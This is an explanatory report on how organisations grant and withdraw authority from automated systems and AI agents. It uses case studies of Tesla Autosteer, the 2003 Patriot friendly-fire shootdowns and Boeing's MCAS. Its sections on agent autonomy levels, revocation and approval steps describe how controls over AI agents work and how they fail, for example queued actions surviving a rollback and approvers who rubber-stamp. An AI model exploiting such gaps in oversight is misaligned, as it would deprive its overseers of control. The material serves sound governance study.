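# Lessons from automation rollbacks for expanding AI agents' delegated authority

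## What does it mean to give automation authority and take it back?

Organisations have long let machines act without asking a person first, in places such as cockpits, stock exchanges and benefits offices. After failures, they have often withdrawn part of that permission. They now face the same choices with AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money.

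In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles over Autosteer, a feature that steers the car while the driver remains responsible for it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the US road-safety regulator had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla sent the cars a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla described changes to when and for whom Autosteer would run, but did not promise better steering. In April 2024, the regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

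Delegated authority is the set of actions a system may take without a person approving each one, and the limits on those actions. A rollback is a deliberate reduction of that authority after a failure or a warning, and restoration gives back what a rollback took away. Engineers often use "rollback" for reverting, or returning software to an earlier version, but that is a different operation. Tesla, for example, reduced Autosteer's authority by installing newer software.

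### Authority, capability and access

A system's capability is what it can do, and its access is the files, accounts, tools and machines it can reach. Neither determines what it is allowed to do. An office agent might be able to write a correct payment order and hold the password to the company's bank account, yet have no permission to pay anyone.

Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from a digital identity standards group, points out that a system can perform a task accurately while exceeding its authority. It can also do damage while staying within its authority, if whoever granted that authority set the limits badly. Among human staff, rules and professional norms separate what people are able to do from what they are allowed to do. Software needs explicit controls for this, and without them a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

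The oil company ExxonMobil deliberately allows two of its systems to do less than they can. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system on five levels of capability and five of permitted autonomy. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and finish the job from a general goal, which is capability level four. The company holds it at permission level three, where a person watches and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data systems downstream. The second system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but it may only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Separate ratings let managers lower a system's permission without reassessing its capability.

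An agent's level of access also doesn't determine its level of authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but has a great deal of autonomy because it runs all day unsupervised. Another agent might have many tools but little autonomy because it asks its user for guidance before continuing.

In practice, access often enforces the limits on authority, and it tends to do so crudely. A manager who tells an agent to pay the usual suppliers has several conditions in mind, but the credential the agent receives may give it access to the payment system without recording any of them. Bucci and Lu see a persistent problem in this gap between the grant as the grantor understands it and as the software represents it.

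### The directions in which authority grows

Suppose a small company uses an agent to handle its invoices and correspondence. At first the agent only sorts incoming invoices. The company can then expand its authority to new kinds of action, letting it draft replies, then send them, then pay bills. Bucci and Lu distinguish execution from advice, which can sway a decision. On their account, a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something.

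Authority also grows with the size of each action, such as paying £10,000 instead of £100, and with the operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks and circumstances in which the system may act. For example, an agent that could pay only long-standing suppliers may gain permission to pay new ones abroad. Standing permission also gives an agent more authority than permission for one afternoon's work. Speed matters too, because many small actions can add up quickly. An agent limited to £50 per payment could still spend £50,000 in an hour if it can make a thousand payments in that time, perhaps before anyone notices.

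Reversibility affects how much each of these increases matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies executing a trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. It recommends stricter controls on the irreversible actions. The classification depends on the setting. Zheng and colleagues note that a coding agent's change to a software repository can usually be undone, whereas a command to an industrial chemical process cannot.

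The last dimension is the person's role. They may have to approve an action beforehand, have a chance to veto it, or learn of it only afterwards. How close a veto comes to approval, rather than notification, depends on how long the person has to respond and whether they are watching.

Authority can grow along these lines without any formal decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The gradual rise looks like accumulating trust, though some of it may reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, describes a similar ratchet in organisations under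 pressure to produce more. It recommends that teams keep a register of what they have delegated, at what level and why, alongside the performance record.

### Scales of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale for how authority is divided between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level up, it acts unless the person vetoes in time. At higher levels, it acts and reports afterwards, and at the top it decides alone and ignores the person.

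A single ladder doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so the invoice agent could read every bill unaided but have no authority to pay them. They also observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. For example, a clerk who used to enter payments might now check them instead.

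For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed a five-level scale in 2025, which they built around the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and may suggest steps | Directs the whole workflow and decides on every suggestion |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the plan or the work, and take over at any time |
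| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or rejects, and supplies missing passwords |
| Observer | Plans, acts and gets round obstacles alone | Reads the activity log and has an emergency off-switch |

They argue that the level is a design choice and that the same agent with the same tools could run at any of the five. They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

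The scale mainly measures the user's involvement. An agent at the observer level may have almost no authority if it can only rearrange a calendar, while a user at the approver level may be approving six-figure payments. Saying that an agent runs "at level four" therefore doesn't specify how large its actions can be, how fast it can take them or where it can act. Those limits need to be stated separately, and a rollback can tighten any of them without changing the agent's level.

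### Six forms of rollback

The invoice agent could lose authority in any of these ways:

- An added approval step. The agent has paid a supplier twice, so a clerk must now confirm each payment.
- A forbidden mode. The manager switches off automatic replies altogether and leaves drafting on.
- Narrower operating conditions. The agent may pay only suppliers already on the company's books.
- A smaller limit. The largest payment it can make alone drops from £5,000 to £200.
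- A temporary halt. The agent makes no payments until someone has traced an error.
- Permanent removal. The company takes payments away from the agent for good and gives them to a clerk.

Real rollbacks combine these forms. Tesla's recall tightened the conditions for switching Autosteer on and added a way to halt it for individual drivers. The forms also place different demands on the organisation. An approval step keeps the agent working but takes somebody's attention every day. A halt or removal requires a fallback, which is a person, procedure or simpler system that can take over the work. Without one, managers may hesitate to stop the agent. *HAIF* calls for teams to be able to hand work back to people "without friction or stigma", so that reducing an agent's authority is a routine decision rather than an admission of failure.

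A decision to roll back automation needs technical enforcement to take effect. *HAIF* covers team practice, while *Delegation Rights* (2026) sets out the technical requirements for revoking the authority of agents that act inside a user's existing accounts. Revocation should cancel the agent's live credentials and stop any pending automated actions, but let the user keep the account. If the manager withdraws payment rights at noon and the agent has already queued forty payments for the evening, a rollback that covers only new instructions lets all forty through. Bucci and Lu add that a system that checks permission only at the start of a session may keep acting under authority it has lost. Even with a check at every action, a payment can coincide with the revocation of payment rights, so someone has to decide beforehand whether an action under way may finish.

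### Supervisory control and automation bias

In most of these arrangements, a machine acts while a person watches and can step in, which engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe a cycle of five steps in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. One door is easy to watch, but in a complex system, they write, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening and may not be able to weigh all the relevant factors even with the information available. The system therefore has to select what to show and raise an alert when something needs attention, so the supervisor partly depends on the machine for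 evidence about how it is working. Supervision can still be active under these conditions. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer individual actions than newcomers but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. Tesla's president tested Autopilot shortly before the first fatal US crash involving the system, in 2016, and admitted in an email that he had missed exits while absorbed in calls and messages. Errors of commission can also do harm in office work. The UK Post Office prosecuted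 hundreds of sub-postmasters based on a faulty accounting system, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong. Automation bias can defeat the first form of rollback, the added approval step, because the step protects nobody if the approver clicks through without checking. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem for agents at the approver level. The approval step also works only if the approver still has the skill to judge the work.

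### Learning from failures that somebody noticed

Histories of rollbacks start from failures that somebody noticed, connected to the automation and wrote down. A crash easily meets those conditions, but a slow error spread over thousands of files may go unnoticed for years, and an office manager who quietly takes payment rights away from an agent leaves no public record. These histories also almost entirely omit the expansions of authority that went well.

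Anthropic's study offers a limited view of authority growing without incident, which accident investigators would have no reason to examine. Between August and December 2025, the success rate of the company's staff on their hardest tasks with Claude Code doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are the company's account of its own product. Across nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The AI itself made those classifications, and they measure exposure to risk rather than failures.

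Calculating how often expansions of authority fail requires counting the successes too. Ten failures among twenty expansions would be a strong argument against expanding, but the same ten case files could come from twenty thousand expansions, a failure rate of one in two thousand. Likewise, finding that every failed system had a hurried review means little until someone finds out how many successful systems had one too.

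Cases are much better evidence about mechanisms than about frequency. A single well-documented accident can establish that a chain of events is possible, refute a claim that a safeguard always works, and show at which step a different limit would have interrupted the chain. Estimating how often such chains occur requires records that also cover uneventful work, such as the register that *HAIF* recommends teams keep.

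## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft, and what was restricted afterwards?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men aboard. Another friendly pilot fired on a Patriot radar, believing it had targeted the plane. Patriot is an air defence system that can fire with or without a person's approval, depending on its mode. According to an Army psychologist who later studied the incidents, after the first loss commanders added a check before launch but left the automatic mode on. The second loss came less than two weeks after the first.

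### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar detects an object and follows its path, or track. A computer then classifies the track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object replies to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The soldiers see the result as a symbol on the screen and can call up more data, such as the track's speed, if they have time. A battalion command centre receives reports from several batteries and can order them to engage.

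John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence the computer's engagement logic as it runs.

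Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where a computer has more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles because people could not work through the steps of an engagement quickly enough. After the war, the Army was confident in the mode and kept relying on it, although Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

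The evidence for that confidence was weak. The military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80% in 1991, but congressional auditors later concluded that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, killing its crew of two. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight profile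 met those criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder did not respond to the battery's encrypted query, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all Coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

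The Ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire or wait, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, but the gap matters because a minute might have allowed a further check. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

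US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry said the crew launched the missile themselves after the track had met every criterion. Leaving the launch decision to humans did not protect the Tornado, because the crew relied on the same faulty classification as the computer and had little else to go on.

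### The F-16

The following day, 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but injuring nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic so they could take cover, and that its radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site, according to the summary of an inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

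If the report about the crew is right, they had a veto but nobody was at the screens to use it. The Board's brief account omits the state of the F-16's transponder, the battery's communications and the time available, so this event supports fewer conclusions than the other two.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier after a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the fighting, reported a missile heading towards it and the troops it protected. Each report made the operators more confident in the others.

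Hawley gives a different account of the error. He writes that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars or from another source. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the expected target and found White's jet instead. If he is right, a working transponder on the jet might not have prevented the launch, because the computer was not tracking the jet. The agreement between batteries would also have been weak evidence of a missile if the same interference had affected both radars.

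The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, adds details from unnamed Army sources. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The crew could have opened a tab with data on the target's speed, which would have helped them tell an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. Navy officials told White's father that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after White reported seeing them launch.

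An Army board later concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley attributes that judgement to hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

White's wingman survived a similar error. According to Riggs's sources, another battery about 100 miles to the south also had an F/A-18, the wingman's, on its screen as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further back and had time to examine the flight data, and they held fire. The two crews belonged to the same battalion and used the same kind of equipment, so the extra time probably explains much of the difference in outcome. The details are hard to check because, Riggs reports, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

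### What commanders restricted, and what they left open

Neither the Ministry's summary nor the Board's sets out an order limiting when Patriots could fire. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists new satellite radios, better classification software and revised procedures, but no such order. The main evidence for the restrictions comes from Hawley, who had read inquiry documents and interviewed people involved. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a newsletter article that cites the historian Lambeth, describes another restriction.

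| Event | Restriction reported afterwards | What official sources confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Launchers on standby, with automatic mode still on (Hawley) | Central Command's F/A-18 findings mention procedures for reaching launch status, but not when or why they began |
| F-16 | None tied to this event | An Army lessons briefing later in 2003 advised manual operation |
| F/A-18 | No shot without specific Air Force approval, even in self-defence (Hawley); no fully automatic launcher mode (Trench Art) | The Army announced technical and procedural changes, without describing limits on firing |

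The Army briefing in the table said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive reported this as advice against automatic operation. In the Ministry's summary, though, an "autonomous" battery is one working without full links to headquarters. Whether a battery has those links is a separate matter from whether its computer fires without the crew's approval.

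The most instructive of these restrictions was the order to put launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before anything could fire. The computer could still detect, classify and prepare to engage targets, but it could not launch. This stopped immediate automatic fire, but it did not correct the faulty classification or require anyone to approve a particular target. The standby status was the only barrier to firing, and an order to ready the launchers removed it.

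The tactical director understood "ready" as an order to prepare, but in automatic mode it was effectively permission to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. In semi-automatic mode, a person would have had one more decision to make after the same order, although that mode is poorly suited to ballistic missiles.

Central Command's findings partly support this account. NBC News Clone quotes them as saying that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process". If the battery had to obtain launch status, it was not free to fire at any moment. The findings don't link that arrangement to the Tornado, and Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement while with the battalion, although launchers can go on standby without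 such a change. The F/A-18 was probably shot down despite an earlier restriction, but the claim that commanders ordered that restriction because of the Tornado depends on Hawley's account.

There were warnings before the first shootdown. While Riggs was in Kuwait before the invasion, a contractor ran into the command post shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. A Patriot unit in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, acknowledged that Patriot units had not shared reports of such anomalies across the region. Commanders who did not know that false tracks were widespread had less reason to restrict automatic fire before anyone was killed.

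### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. First, the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot, ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Board judged that Patriot's operating methods, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new displays, software and training.

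Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the system misidentifies one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile and correctly raises an alarm for all nine real missiles. This error rate is illustrative, since nobody has published the real one. The system would then produce about four false alarms, so friendly aircraft would account for about 31% of its roughly thirteen alarms.

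The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate:

| Illustrative error rate | Expected false alarms | False share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 82% |

A classifier that correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly flights can therefore be wrong in nearly a third of its alarms. If the same classifier faced 900 real missiles instead of nine, with the same number of friendly sorties, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. A test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft could thus make automatic fire look safe without showing how it would perform over Iraq.

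The calculation counts each sortie as one chance for a misreading. But the Board pointed out that some 60 batteries might each observe an aircraft many times, so the possible observations ran into the millions. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Operators must have dismissed nearly all of them. On the day after White's death, one crew reportedly saw fifteen supposed missiles at once and did not fire, although it had the authority to.

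Hawley calculates that two of eleven US Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the figure is about one in 20,500. The rate per sortie is useful to a pilot judging the risk of flying, but a commander deciding whether to trust an alarm needs to know how often alarms are wrong. The 18% is closer to what the commander needs, though it leaves out the alarms that crews rejected. Eleven engagements are also too few for a stable estimate. If they were independent trials, two errors would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 50%.

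### Trust, training and "undisciplined automation"

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through what he described as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

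The shootdowns stemmed partly from what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate tasks, and organisations adopt the result, without due regard for how people will perform the remaining work. Patriot's operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, but Hawley found that developers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to prepare people for them. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but the problem was not fully fixed in software, and operator training did not include the warnings. The developers assumed that operators would compensate, but no test had confirmed that they could.

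Poor training made matters worse. Crews practised fixed drills and passed by completing them correctly, so they had little experience of deciding when the computer was wrong. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Automation bias was predictable under those conditions. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

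*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets a stricter test of human control. It counts a firing decision as human only if the operator consciously judges the situation rather than merely going along with the system's recommendation. By that standard, it is doubtful that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in control, even though the crew launched the missile themselves.

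Hawley had argued against automatic mode in 1992, so he had reason to see the 2003 shootdowns as vindication. His broad account does not establish how much each cause contributed, and the crew that spared White's wingman presumably had much the same training. Still, the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently criticised how the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

The Army's corrections had mixed results. It began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classifications. When it tested new software and a new command arrangement in 2006, Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent." The crews had not met their training goals before the test, which made the new equipment hard to judge. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still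 occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### The comparison with Aegis

The new arrangement borrowed from the US Navy's Aegis air defence system. An Aegis cruiser fights from a combat information centre, where a team assembles the air picture and can question a proposed engagement. The Army had relied on two people in a van, and Hawley reports that it had implicitly accepted that this was "no longer viable". It therefore tried adding a fire coordination centre, similar in concept to the cruiser's centre, to the battalion's command post. If the new centre proved successful, it would take over firing decisions. It was meant to give decision-makers a fuller picture, though the Army still had to show that they could use it fast enough.

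Larger teams can fail too, as the Navy's record shows. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, which Hawley lists among the warnings Patriot's developers neglected. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, and the crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the investigation found the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and the team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it.

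The cruiser had returned to Red Sea operations three days earlier and had missed the planning for that day's strikes, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy also blamed a lack of joint training with the rest of the carrier's group and of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who challenge a decision they think is wrong. People ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Patriot battery in the Tornado case had too few people and too little information, whereas *Gettysburg* had a full team that did not work together well enough to correct its captain.

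These incidents show that adding people to a decision helps only if they have a reliable picture of the airspace and can stop a launch in time. The incidents are not enough to tell whether Aegis or Patriot practice is safer, because there is no accompanying count of the engagements each system handled correctly.

### The case for automatic fire

Automatic engagement exists because some attacks leave no time for deliberation. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that people cannot carry out each step of a ballistic missile engagement, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that insisted on close control. Trusting the system too little can also get people killed. A battery that holds fire on a real missile may leave thousands of troops exposed, and in 2003 commanders feared that Iraq's missiles might carry chemical warheads.

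The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and the Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. In a 2004 statement, the Army counted all nine as successes. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The Board still recommended more operator control, because it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time.

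The restriction imposed after the F/A-18 shootdown shows how a rollback can weaken a defense. Hawley writes that requiring specific Air Force approval for every shot in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. Patriot batteries didn't fire again during the invasion, but by luck there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept. The absence of further friendly shootdowns therefore doesn't show that the restriction struck a good balance between protecting aircraft and stopping missiles. Hawley reported that similar limits were still in force in 2017.

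Restricting fire by type of target would have been a narrower alternative. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, who asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies, and called for much more restrictive rules. But the computer had labelled both aircraft as missiles, so a ban on firing at aircraft would have saved neither. A rule that allowed fire only at ballistic missiles would have spared the Tornado, but not White, whose jet the operators took for a ballistic missile. It would also have left batteries defenceless against real anti-radiation missiles.

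## How did the Boeing 737 MAX's flight software gain authority without a new review?

In March 2016, Boeing let a piece of flight-control software move part of the tail of its new airliner, the 737 MAX, about four times as far as before and in more kinds of flight. The company did not update the main safety assessment to match. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings led the software to push the nose down repeatedly. All 346 people aboard died. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until Boeing had reduced the software's authority.

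### What the software did

An airliner's tail carries a small horizontal wing called the stabiliser. Pilots raise or lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser's rear edge, which they move by pushing or pulling the control column. They can also trim the aircraft, which means tilting the whole stabiliser with electric switches or a hand-turned wheel so the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevator may not be able to counteract it.

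Boeing added the software because of the MAX's engines. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces the decision to 2011, when Boeing faced competition from a more efficient Airbus. Boeing chose to fit larger engines to its existing 737, which sits so low that the engines had to be mounted further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engines' new position tended to push the nose up further, towards a stall. In one test manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken, although the rules required a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software, which it called the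 Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, then reversed the movement once the angle fell. Pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

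### How its authority grew

In the original design, MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, which rarely happens on airline flights. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

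The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, notes that this change extended MCAS to flight at 1g, the force of ordinary level flight. The g-force condition could no longer prevent MCAS from activating at 1g, so a single false angle-of-attack reading was enough to trigger it.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can damage them. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, another engineer raised the issue of faulty readings, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either accident.

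The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation, with no limit on the total, much like a £50 cap on each payment by an agent that can make a thousand payments. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting decided against redesigning the system to handle false readings and against more flight tests. Boeing reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would restore the trim after each. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

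### Which assessments Boeing updated

Boeing reconsidered the danger after the March 2016 change. Its pilots tried the new version in a simulator and kept the existing hazard rating for normal flight, "major", which is two levels below "catastrophic". But the simulator tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. On a real flight, the false reading that caused this movement would also shake the captain's column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of this at once.

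Other documents fell behind the design:

| Document | Treatment of the 2016 expansion |
|---|---|
| Hazard rating | Boeing re-evaluated it in a simulator and left it unchanged |
| System safety assessment | Boeing did not update it beyond the earlier, high-speed version |
| Analysis of single and combined failures | It covered only the high-speed version |
| Certification plans | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
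| Internal requirements sheets | Boeing updated them, but found no record of sharing them with the FAA |
| Pilots' manual | Boeing obtained permission to remove MCAS |

Boeing did not revise the safety assessment because it considered high-speed flight the critical case, which the original assessment already covered. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so a larger tilt at low speed is not necessarily more dangerous than a small one at high speed. That comparison did not account for the difference in how often a false reading could trigger the software, or for what else the crew would be dealing with when it did.

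The failure analysis had a similar gap. Boeing examined one extreme case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. It did not separately examine a single false reading, which is more likely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this had hidden the danger of a single sensor failure.

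Boeing also used the rarity of some flight conditions to meet its safety target for MCAS. It rated an MCAS failure in conditions beyond the normal range "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing assumed a one-in-1,000 chance of being in those conditions and multiplied the system's failure probability by that figure, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as one in 10,000. The panel objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

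### Why the old safety argument stopped working

Boeing's case for MCAS depended on pilots noticing a fault and correcting it within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the old and new limits had different consequences for a slow pilot:

| Time before the pilot responds | Tilt under the 0.6-degree limit | Tilt under the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
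| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

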